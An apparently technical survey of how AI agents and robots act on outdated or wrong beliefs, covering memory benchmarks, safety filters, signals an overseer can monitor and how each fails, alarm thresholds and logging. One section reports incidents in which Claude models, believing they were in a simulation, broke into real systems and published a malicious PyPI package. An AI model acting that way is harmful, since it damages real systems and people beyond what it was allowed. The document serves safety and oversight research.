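Language-model agents, like robots, need different ways to correct outdated facts about the present and outdated rules about how the world works. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the two in separate records. The record of facts describes the current situation and starts afresh with each task. The record of rules carries over from task to task, and its rules take the form "if condition C holds, action A leads to result Y". For example, the agent learned that putting an object in the fridge cools it only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge.

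Before each action, the agent predicts the result. If the prediction fails, the agent proposes a rule that would explain the failure. The rule can't influence decisions until it passes tests in several tasks and with different objects, and the event that suggested it isn't enough evidence. If a later observation contradicts an accepted rule, the agent narrows the rule to the cases that the evidence still supports. If too little support remains, the agent stops using the rule but keeps the evidence in case the rule becomes valid again.

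The researchers tested this in a grid world where one of three keys opens a door to a room with a box. After 20 of the 40 episodes, a different key opens the door, without any announcement. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives success rates before and after the switch:

| Version of the task | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only if the door is shut | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 62%, 95% |
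| Unlocked door needs a second push | 2%, 0% | 7%, 17% | 78%, 82% |
| Easier control | 48%, 50% | 20%, 27% | 83%, 78% |

EvoBelief's rate starts low in the top row partly because the agent spends its early episodes on experiments. Without those experiments, it did no better than the agent that learned no rules. The results show that EvoBelief can replace an outdated rule, but they provide little evidence about whether it does so better than other learners. WorldEvolver, an earlier system that also learns during operation, had rarely solved these tasks before the switch, so it had hardly any correct rules to unlearn.

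Chance also played no part in these tests, where a key either opened a door or didn't. If an action sometimes fails by chance, one contradicting observation may be noise, and the researchers note that the method would then need statistical tests instead of simple counts.

### STALE: old facts that nobody has contradicted

People rarely announce that something they said earlier no longer holds. For example, a user who told an assistant that they cycle to work every day may later mention a broken leg without mentioning cycling. For *STALE* (May 2026), Chao, Bai and colleagues built 400 such scenarios, each in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (word pieces). In half of them, the new remark concerns the same fact as the earlier one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, the new remark concerns a different fact that undermines the earlier one,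 as the broken leg does.

Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if the old fact were still true, for example a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, for example a request for a commuting plan for the week. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched people's in 95.8 per cent of the cases that people checked.

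| System | Direct question | False assumption | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

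Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing systems. Among the other language models, Qwen3.5-9B scored 14.6 per cent overall, GPT-5.4 nano 9.8, GPT-4o mini 8.7, MiniMax-M2.5 5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B 2.6. LightMem was the best of five existing memory systems. The other four, Zep, LiCoMemory, A-mem and mem-0, scored between 5 and 8.3 per cent.

Failed retrieval explains only part of these scores. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 67.8 per cent of the open requests, but its answer was still wrong in 78.6 per cent of those cases. The errors began when the system saved the new remark. In 60.5 per cent of cases it found the outdated entry among the three most similar ones, but it flagged only 3.3 per cent of these entries as needing an update. The store then held both old and new facts, with nothing to show which were current.

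CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, updates its memory when a new remark arrives. A language model decides whether to keep each possibly affected entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the present value as unknown. The search includes related topics, so news of an injury also brings up entries about commuting. When answering a question, the system treats only entries still marked as active as current facts.

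This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, mostly through gains on the first two kinds of question. On open requests, which are closest to ordinary use, CUPMem scored 37.5 per cent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system.

### Newer models and checks on the draft answer

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) ran the benchmark on Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 39.5 per cent. This score doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Sonnet 5 received short excerpts instead of the whole history, and the excerpts contained both the old and the new remark in only 58 per cent of scenarios.

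They also explain that open requests are hard to check because an answer can rely on an outdated assumption without stating it. The usual way to verify an answer is to list its claims and compare each one with the evidence, but a plan for a weekend in Seattle needn't state that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 checked draft answers this way, it found the outdated assumption for 88 per cent of direct questions and all questions with a false assumption, but for only 38 per cent of open requests.

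Sun and He therefore start from the facts that have changed. Their program lists each change it finds in the memory, such as a move from Seattle to Austin, and checks whether the draft fits the new value. It verifies that both values come from real entries and that the new one is later, then has the draft rewritten if necessary. This raised the score to 73.6 per cent. A similar system with the same evidence and number of model calls, but no list of changes, scored 69.2 per cent.

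The checks also changed answers that had nothing wrong with them. In a set of examples without conflicts, the full system rewrote 80 per cent of the answers, mostly to add a question to the user, and judges considered most of those questions unnecessary. A version that only repaired answers rewrote 3 per cent and scored 72.3. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the method produced no clear improvement.

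The same memory system can score very differently on different tests. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), six systems scored between 42.8 and 95.5 per cent when GPT-5.6 answered from the entries they retrieved. The best was A-MEM, which had scored 5.1 per cent on STALE with a much weaker model and different questions. The systems were consistently worse at naming the source of a fact than at giving its current value. Genies describes Memora, a benchmark that spans months of simulated conversation, and calls the results "humbling". It spot-checked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 as well as older models.

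### Dates and expiry dates on memories

To replace an old entry, a program must recognise that a new one concerns the same fact. *StaleBench* (2026) treats this as a separate step, and it can easily fail. For example, a program may not connect the new entry "moved the blue pallet to the loading bay" with the older "pallet 12 is in aisle 3". *StaleBench* also warns that a memory product may advertise a mechanism for keeping facts up to date without actually running it.

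One outdated fact among many may be enough to make a language model give a false answer. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered questions using ten retrieved facts. It made things up in 72 to 78 per cent of cases when at least one fact was outdated, and in 18 to 30 per cent when none was. The paper calls this link causal, but the difference may arise because questions about facts that change are harder.

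An *expiry date* limits how long the agent relies on a fact without checking it. If a fact changes $r$ times per hour on average, at random, the probability that it hasn't changed after $t$ hours is $e^{-rt}$. To rely on it only while this probability is at least $p$, set the expiry at

$$t = \frac{-\ln p}{r}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the entry for a pallet that people move once every 100 hours expires after 10.5 hours, and the entry for a home address that changes once every ten years expires after about a year. At expiry, the fact is still right nine times out of ten, so the agent should check it rather than delete it. If the burden of a check and the harm from an error are known, the interval can be based on those instead. An expiry date doesn't account for sudden news, such as a broken leg, which makes the cycling entry unusable that day, however recent the entry is.

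Dates help only if they are correct. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry that put a meeting in room B and an old note that put it in room A. The three larger models ignored the old note when it had no misleading features. But when the note looked newer than the calendar entry and had other misleading features, the largest model followed it every time. A false date affected the two largest models more than the two smallest, and a date one day later than the calendar entry's was enough to have this effect.

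An agent could easily misdate a fact by accident. For example, it might tidy its notes in June and save a fact from January with the June date, which would make the fact look new. The software should record the date the fact was observed and keep that date when the agent rewrites the note. Dates and other labels improved accuracy for all four models, but mainly for the larger two. When a program resolved conflicts between old and new values beforehand and gave the models only the current value, all four were nearly always right.

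### The gap between checking and acting

A fact can also go stale in the seconds between a check and the action that relies on it. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how it affects language-model agents, which read something in one step and act on it in a later one. According to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the 66 test tasks in *Mind the Gap* produced such flaws in 12 per cent of runs, and combining three defences lowered this to 8 per cent. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that agents that use a web browser are exposed because the page can change while the model decides what to click, and the agent has no standard way to freeze it. Checking the page again just before the click shortens the gap but does not eliminate it.

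For files and databases, a *conditional write* can close the gap:

1. The agent reads version 7 of the stock file, which puts pallet 12 in aisle 3, and plans an order.
2. Meanwhile, another program records that the pallet has gone to the loading bay. The file is now at version 8.
3. The agent sends its change with the condition that the file must still be at version 7.
4. The storage system compares 7 with 8 and refuses the write, so the other program's entry survives.
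5. The agent reads version 8, changes its plan and tries again with the condition "version 8". This time the write succeeds and creates version 9.

The comparison in step 4 is exact and needs no language model. It works as a simple innovation, because the agent expected 7 and the file is at 8. The storage system must compare and write in one indivisible operation, or another program could change the file between the comparison and the write.

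A new version doesn't always make the plan wrong, since someone may only have corrected a spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues compared several conditions for 16 kinds of operation on a real database, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. They timed the other program's change to fall exactly into the gap:

| What the system checks | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked a write | Operations completed safely |
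|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | – | – |
| The facts, in a separate step before the write | 45.5% | – | – |
| Whether anything in the database has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether this record's version has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the facts the action needs still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check was useless here because the change always came after it. In practice, that would happen less often. Checking the facts themselves worked best, but only for listed facts. In five further situations where the danger was not on the list, the unsafe write went through every time.

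The version number must come from the software that read the file, not from the language model. In 43.7 per cent of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had received. If the agent in the example had read version 7 but written "8" by mistake, the storage system would have accepted its outdated change. Across all three models in the main test, using the model's own number let through unsafe writes in 4.9 per cent of decisions, while using the number recorded by the software let through none.

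### Benchmarks in which the world changes

Most agent benchmarks keep the agent's environment fixed, so they can't test whether an agent notices a change. Several newer ones alter the environment between tasks. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's tools and data as a network of dependencies, so that a program can add, reorganise or remove parts. *EvoArena* (2026) turns existing tests in areas such as software engineering into chains of successive versions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) bases its changes on a study of how real tool servers have changed.

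Unannounced changes are a harder test. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), the environment changes just before certain tasks, and the agent can detect the change only through its tools. It has to revise the knowledge that the change affected and keep the rest, and its budget is too small to explore everything again. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents must discover hidden rules that later drift. The paper concludes that current agents are still limited in both exploring and adapting, although the benchmark's rules are much simpler than those of the real world. In a few benchmarks, the data an agent is using can also change during a task. Zheng and colleagues list τ²-bench and Gaia2, where another participant or the passage of time can cause such changes.

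### A picture that was wrong from the start

An agent's context can also be wrong from the start. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a fictional exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The models saw considerable evidence that the systems were real but tended to disregard or misread it.

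Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was working in a copy of the entire internet. It later recognised the mistake and stopped, but in most reruns from earlier points it continued the attack. (Claude Opus 4.7 did recognise that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it.)

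An agent can explain away any amount of evidence that it is on the real internet by assuming that a simulation could be a perfect copy. Suppose the agent's instructions make a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign of reality is five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Three independent signs then make the real internet slightly more likely, at odds of 125 to 99. But if the agent reasons each time that a good enough simulation would produce the same sign, the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, just as a Kalman filter with a gain of zero ignores every new measurement.

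The belief was false when the model first read it, so it was never stale. An expiry date or a version number wouldn't have helped, and rereading the instructions would only have confirmed the error. As in belief inertia, an early belief determined how the agent treated later observations. Anthropic found that separate copies of Mythos 5, when given the same tool outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Judging new evidence without the earlier context could therefore help against both this failure and belief inertia.

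Correcting the belief may not be enough, however. The household agents did better once they had the right description of the room. But when Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 largely carried on, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic said the first three incidents happened because the models believed they were in a simulation. It now considers that claim too strong, because it relied on what the models said about themselves, and attributes the behaviour to recklessness as well as biased reasoning.

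## Signals that show an overseer an agent is acting on an outdated picture

An overseer, meaning a person or program that can interrupt an agent, usually can't compare the agent's world model with the world directly, so it has to rely on indirect signals. Each of these can fail to show that the model is badly out of date. Three come from the model's own calculations: the error in its predictions, the disagreement among several predictors, and the consistency of its safety estimates. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares all three by changing the world around a simulated car.

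### A car that moves faster than its model expects

The car's world model was a DreamerV3 network trained on 1,500 drives at normal speed. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. A *safety filter* checked each action the driving policy proposed and substituted a safer one if necessary. Such filters use a learned safety value $V(z)$, which is positive if the car can still avoid a collision from latent state $z$ and negative if it cannot.

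They compared their own filter with three others. LatentSafe uses the safety value without adapting it. UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), adds an ensemble of five to ten networks that predict the next latent state, and treats states where their predictions differ widely as unsafe. ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), compares the safety value of an action with the value it computes after the next observation. If the value falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the score is 0.2. High scores make the filter intervene sooner.

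In the slippery zone, the ensemble's disagreement hardly changed and stayed below its alarm threshold until the car collided. All the networks had been trained on drives at normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the value after each observation was no lower than the value before it. Both values came from a network trained inside the faulty model. The prediction error, the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image, rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. Cao and Bansal's filter, which uses this error, steered the car away in time.

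The experiment is a case study, so it shows that disagreement and self-consistency can miss a change, but it doesn't measure how often they do. In Huriot and colleagues' own tests on two simulated navigation tasks, ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a fixed-threshold filter, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A filter that uses prediction error needs to know how much error to allow for. Cao and Bansal use *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data whose distribution changes over time. The method keeps a list of past errors and sets a radius $q_t$ that should contain the next one. The radius is the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the list, so with $\alpha_t = 0.2$ it is larger than 80 per cent of past errors. After each step, the method adjusts $\alpha_t$:

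$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. With these settings, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a hit raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore offsets four hits, which matches the target of one miss in five. Five misses in a row take $\alpha_t$ from 0.2 to 0, and the radius becomes infinite.

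An infinite radius can't be exceeded, so $\alpha_t$ never falls far below 0, and for a similar reason it never rises far above 1. The hits and misses must therefore nearly balance over time. Gibbs and Candès use this to prove that after $T$ steps

$$\left|\frac{\text{number of misses}}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1) + \lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

The proof makes no assumption about where the errors come from. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the limit is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. A larger step size tightens the limit and speeds up the response to a change, but makes the radius less stable. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility with a step size of only 0.005. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed setting failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while adaptive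 intervals remained reliable.

According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), a guarantee that covers only the average over the whole stream of data is weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction. For example, a robot can meet a target miss rate of 20 per cent even if several of its misses come just before a collision.

### The pessimistic safety check

Cao and Bansal's filter doesn't judge an action only by the predicted next state $\hat z$. It searches all latent states within the radius and uses the lowest safety value it finds:

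$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{z} V(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - \hat z\| \le \min(q_t,\, q_{\max})$$

Suppose the latent state is the distance to an obstacle, and a robot needs 1 metre to stop, so $V(z) = z - 1$. The model predicts a distance of 1.5 metres, and the filter intervenes if the lowest value within a given radius of that prediction is 0.15 or less. With a radius of 0.1 metres, the lowest value is 0.4 and the robot carries on. If larger errors widen the radius to 0.4 metres, the lowest value is 0.1 and the safety policy takes over.

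The cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search away from latent vectors that don't correspond to any physical situation. Cao and Bansal set it from the errors in a separate set of calibration recordings. The filter starts with the radius at this cap, so it is most cautious when it has little data.

Their theorem combines the cap with the adaptive radius. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps in which the error exceeds the capped radius is at most

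$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is the share of steps in a recording that may exceed the cap, and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of recordings that may break this limit. Both were 0.25 in the real-robot experiments. For a 300-step (20-second) episode, the theorem therefore guarantees only a 75 per cent probability that the error stays within the radius about half the time. The theorem limits prediction errors, not accidents, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

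The theorem also assumes that the new episode is exchangeable with the calibration recordings, meaning it could equally well have been one of them. A change in the world breaks this assumption. If the slippery zone causes errors larger than any in the calibration data, the cap stops the radius from growing to match them. The filter may still work, as it did for the car, but the theorem no longer applies. Cao and Bansal add that the filter's own interventions can break the assumption if the calibration recordings don't include recovery movements.

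### Results on robot arms

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. They also created mismatches by changing the length of the model's time step or by delaying its observations by up to four steps. With these mismatches, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but often because it left the task unfinished. Its ensemble disagreed so often in this more complex task that the safety policy kept interrupting the arm until it stalled.

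Cao and Bansal also tested a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings under each of three conditions with each of the four filters, which makes 480 runs. A filter rescued a failed recording if it intervened in time:

- Under normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed recordings.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe did well, because its ensemble had not learned from such movements and disagreed about them.
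- When the observations were ten steps old, or about two-thirds of a second, Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many recordings. The best of the others rescued half as many.

The delayed images looked normal, which may be why UNISafe's ensemble responded too little to them. The pessimistic search takes about 40 milliseconds of computing time per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. Because the runs replayed recordings, they don't show whether UNISafe would also have stalled on the real arm.

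### When uncertainty detects failures

A model's uncertainty may be a better signal than its prediction error. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on failure-free recordings of a two-armed robot plugging in cables in a data centre. The model outputs a standard deviation with each prediction, and its uncertainty is the average of these. Nine of the 16 test recordings ended in failure, mostly a dropped cable. Classifying the recordings by uncertainty was 92.0 per cent accurate, compared with 87.9 per cent for prediction error. Both results varied by about 6 points with the choice of calibration recordings, so the gap could be due to chance.

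Ward and colleagues suggest that high uncertainty indicates an abnormal situation more reliably than prediction error does, because a prediction can turn out right by luck in such a situation. In one recording, the uncertainty rose rapidly before the robot dropped the cable. Prediction error can give such a warning only if an earlier prediction has failed.

This result is compatible with Cao and Bansal's because the two kinds of signal depend on different information. A model computes its uncertainty before it knows the outcome, so it reflects only how unfamiliar the inputs are. The fumbling robot produced unusual images and movements, whereas the car in the slippery zone produced ordinary images and commands, and only the outcome was abnormal. Ward and colleagues also measure uncertainty differently, using the spread that one model predicts rather than the disagreement within an ensemble.

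A change in the dynamics can still raise a model's uncertainty if its input includes enough recent history. Ward and colleagues' uncertainty score also detected reduced friction in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Their model receives a series of past states and actions, so the input itself is unusual when the block has been sliding too far.

*GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Eddy, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulated spacecraft docking with a space station. The score distinguished 20 approaches with an unexpected second spacecraft from 25 normal ones with 98 per cent accuracy. The second spacecraft was clearly visible to the camera, so this too was a case of unfamiliar input.

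Ensemble disagreement becomes less useful the further ahead a Dreamer-type model predicts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states on four simulated tasks. Disagreement started high but soon fell to normal levels, while the gap between predicted and real positions kept growing. The predictions seemed to drift towards situations that were common in training, where all the ensemble's members agree. These situations also tended to have high rewards, so the model predicted better results than the same actions achieved in the simulator. An overseer who looks only at disagreement late in a plan could therefore approve the plan because the predictions have drifted back to familiar situations.

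### Signals from beliefs and behaviour

An overseer can use some signals without access to the model's calculations, so these signals also work for language-model agents. One is the time since the agent last checked a belief, which also determines when a memory expires. It is useful even when no new observation arrives. But it shows only a risk that the belief is outdated, and a belief can become wrong a minute after a check.

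Repeated failures are stronger evidence. If a robot normally fails to lift a pallet one time in 20, the chance of three failures in a row is 1 in 8,000, assuming the failures are independent. But an overseer sees this signal only after the agent has failed several times, and never sees it if the outdated belief keeps the agent from trying, as with the robot that avoids an aisle.

An overseer can also compare what a language-model agent states with its latest observation. For example, the agent may plan to fetch a pallet from a bay that a tool has just reported empty. A separate model can make this comparison without seeing the agent's earlier context, which might bias it. The comparison fails if the agent doesn't state the assumption it relies on. An agent can also state the facts correctly and still act wrongly, as the Anthropic incidents showed.

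| Signal | What it can reveal | When it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Observed prediction error | The world responds differently than the model expects | The agent doesn't observe or use the changed part, or the sensor is wrong in a way that fits the prediction |
| Ensemble disagreement | The situation is unlike the training data | Familiar-looking situations have new outcomes |
| Self-consistency of the safety value | The agent has overestimated how safe an action is | The value before and after the action contains the same error |
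| Time since the last check | A belief has had time to become outdated | The change happened just after a check |
| Repeated failed actions | A belief that the agent acts on is wrong | The agent avoids the action, or the action succeeds but does harm |
| Stated belief against latest observation | The agent has ignored evidence in front of it | The agent doesn't state the belief, or the observation doesn't mention the change |

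Together, these six signals cover more cases than any one alone, but they can still miss a dormant change. The only warning may then be that a long time has passed since the last check.

### Observations that the agent doesn't receive

An overseer can get stronger evidence from observations that the agent hasn't used. Weather centres use such data to test their analyses. Talagrand, in *Objective Validation and Evaluation of Data Assimilation*, argues that the only objective test is a comparison with unbiased data whose errors are independent of those in the data used for the analysis. Even years of innovations (the differences between observations and forecasts) aren't enough without more knowledge of the errors in the forecasts or the observations.

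In *Evaluation of Analysis by Cross-Validation*, Ménard and Deshaies-Jacques measured how misleading it can be to test a map against the data used to make it. They produced ozone maps of North America for 60 summer days from about 1,300 stations, withholding a third of the stations at a time. The differences between map and measurement had a variance of 22.77 (in squared parts per billion) at the stations they used and 51.02 at the withheld stations. As they gave the measurements more weight, the fit kept improving at the used stations, but at the withheld stations it improved at first and then got worse because the map began to follow the noise in individual readings.

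According to Meteorological Technology International, a comparison with independent observations also showed that ECMWF's AIFS-DOP reconstruction was too humid, although its upper-level winds were nearly as accurate as ERA5's.

An overseer can check an agent's map against information the agent doesn't have. For a warehouse robot, this could be images from a ceiling camera or a hand count of pallets. For a language-model agent, it could be a scanner log that the agent can't read. The overseer should choose the map entries to check at random, because the agent's own observations leave out the places it avoids. If 50 entries are all correct, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 6 per cent of the map is wrong.

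Talagrand notes that such a test covers only the quantities that someone has measured, and that the data alone aren't enough to prove they are independent. If the robot and the ceiling camera use the same incorrect floor plan, they may agree on the wrong position. Withholding data also prevents the agent from using them to correct its map. The overseer can reduce this problem by recording what the agent believes, comparing that with the observation, and then passing the observation on. A few sources should remain permanently separate, because an agent that regularly corrects itself from a camera will also adopt that camera's errors.

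### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real events are rare. Suppose an overseer's program checks an agent 1,000 times a day and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks. A real problem occurs once in ten days, and the program catches it 90 per cent of the time. In ten days there are 10,000 checks, which produce about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones on average. The share of alarms that are real is

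$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 100} = 0.9\%.$$

Catching every real problem would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1 per cent. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 8 per cent. Axelsson (1999) likewise concluded, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the false-alarm rate is what limits the performance of software that detects break-ins to computer systems. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* adds that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting.

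Waiting for repeated alarms helps if the problem lasts. Suppose it lasts for three checks, each of which has a 90 per cent chance of catching it:

| Rule for alerting a person | False alerts in ten days | Chance of catching the problem | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm at the first check | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two alarms in three checks | 2 | 97% | 33% |
| Three alarms in a row | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |
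| Three in a row, but false alarms tend to persist | 12.5 | 73% | 6% |

The two middle rows assume that false alarms are independent. In the last row, each false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, as might happen when a robot spends several minutes in an unusually busy aisle. This removes most of the benefit of repeating the same check, so it is better to confirm an alarm with a different sensor.

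Waiting for a third alarm also delays the response. At 1,000 checks a day, the delay is nearly three minutes, which is acceptable for an outdated stock list but not for a car about to hit an obstacle. A rule that requires three alarms would miss any problem that lasts for only two checks.

The false-alarm rate may change after deployment. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, sensor drift and new surroundings can make thresholds set on old data unreliable. *Foresight* (2026), which detects failures in long manipulation tasks, has the same limitation. The changes that make a world model outdated can therefore also make its alarm less reliable. An overseer should keep tracking how many alarms are false and adjust the threshold if that rate changes.

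### Matching the response to the evidence

An overseer doesn't have to choose between ignoring an alarm and stopping the agent. In the example with independent false alarms, the probability of a real problem is 0.9 per cent after one alarm, 45 per cent after two in a row and 99 per cent after three. The response can become stronger as the probability rises:

1. *Look again.* After one alarm, the agent takes a new observation, preferably with another sensor, or rereads the file. If this takes 10 seconds, ten false alarms a day cost less than two minutes.
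2. *Slow down.* After a second alarm, a robot drives more slowly and plans fewer steps ahead. A language-model agent can continue reading but postpones deletions, payments and other actions that it can't undo.
3. *Fall back.* If the evidence persists, the agent switches to a simple behaviour that depends as little as possible on the suspect model, such as stopping or backing out along the path it has just driven.
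4. *Hand over.* If the agent can't resolve the conflict, a person takes control. The agent should be in a stable condition first, because the person needs time to understand the situation.

The thresholds should also depend on the possible harm. If an accident would do 200 times as much harm as slowing down to prevent it, slowing down is worthwhile once the probability of a real problem exceeds 0.5 per cent. In that case, a single alarm is enough reason to slow down.

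A fallback can depend on the same outdated model. Cao and Bansal's safety policy, for example, was trained inside the world model that the filter is supposed to guard against. Huriot and colleagues also don't certify that their safety policy is safe, only that it is safer than continuing by the filter's estimate. Stopping isn't always safe either, such as for a drone in flight.

The overseer also needs a rule for ending the response. Cao and Bansal found that their filter left more tasks unfinished, partly because the main policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. They consider this less harmful than failure, since an unfinished task leaves the system intact. A robot could return to normal operation, slowly at first, after a set number of accurate predictions in a row.

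### What to log

After an incident, investigators need to find out whether the agent received wrong data, drew the wrong conclusion or ignored the right one. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* recommends a time-stamped record that connects what a system perceived, the state it inferred and the action it took. The record should also include the versions of the model and simulator, the decisions of any safety layer and all human interventions. If the world model may have been outdated, it also helps to have the agent's prediction, saved before the observation arrived, and the time when the agent last confirmed the belief in question.

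An entry for the warehouse robot might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of observation | Tuesday, 09:14:02 |
| Prediction | 95% probability that pallet 12 is in bay 7 |
| Observation | Camera 2 finds bay 7 empty |
| Inferred state | 90% probability that pallet 12 is in bay 7 |
| Belief last confirmed | Monday, 16:40 |
| Action | Drive to bay 7 and lift the pallet |
| Model version | 41 |
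| Safety decision | First alarm, look again |
| Human intervention | None |

If the bay was empty, the camera was right, and this entry shows that the robot corrected its belief far too little. If a later check finds the pallet in the bay, the camera was wrong. If similar entries begin with version 41, the latest model update is a likely cause. Without the inferred state, the log would show only that the robot drove to an empty bay.

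Each log entry should record when the sensor made the observation, not when the agent processed it, because a delayed image can otherwise be mistaken for a current one. Software separate from the agent should write the log, since a language model may copy a version number incorrectly. The agent also shouldn't be able to change old entries, or it could replace the record of what it believed on Tuesday with what it learned on Wednesday.
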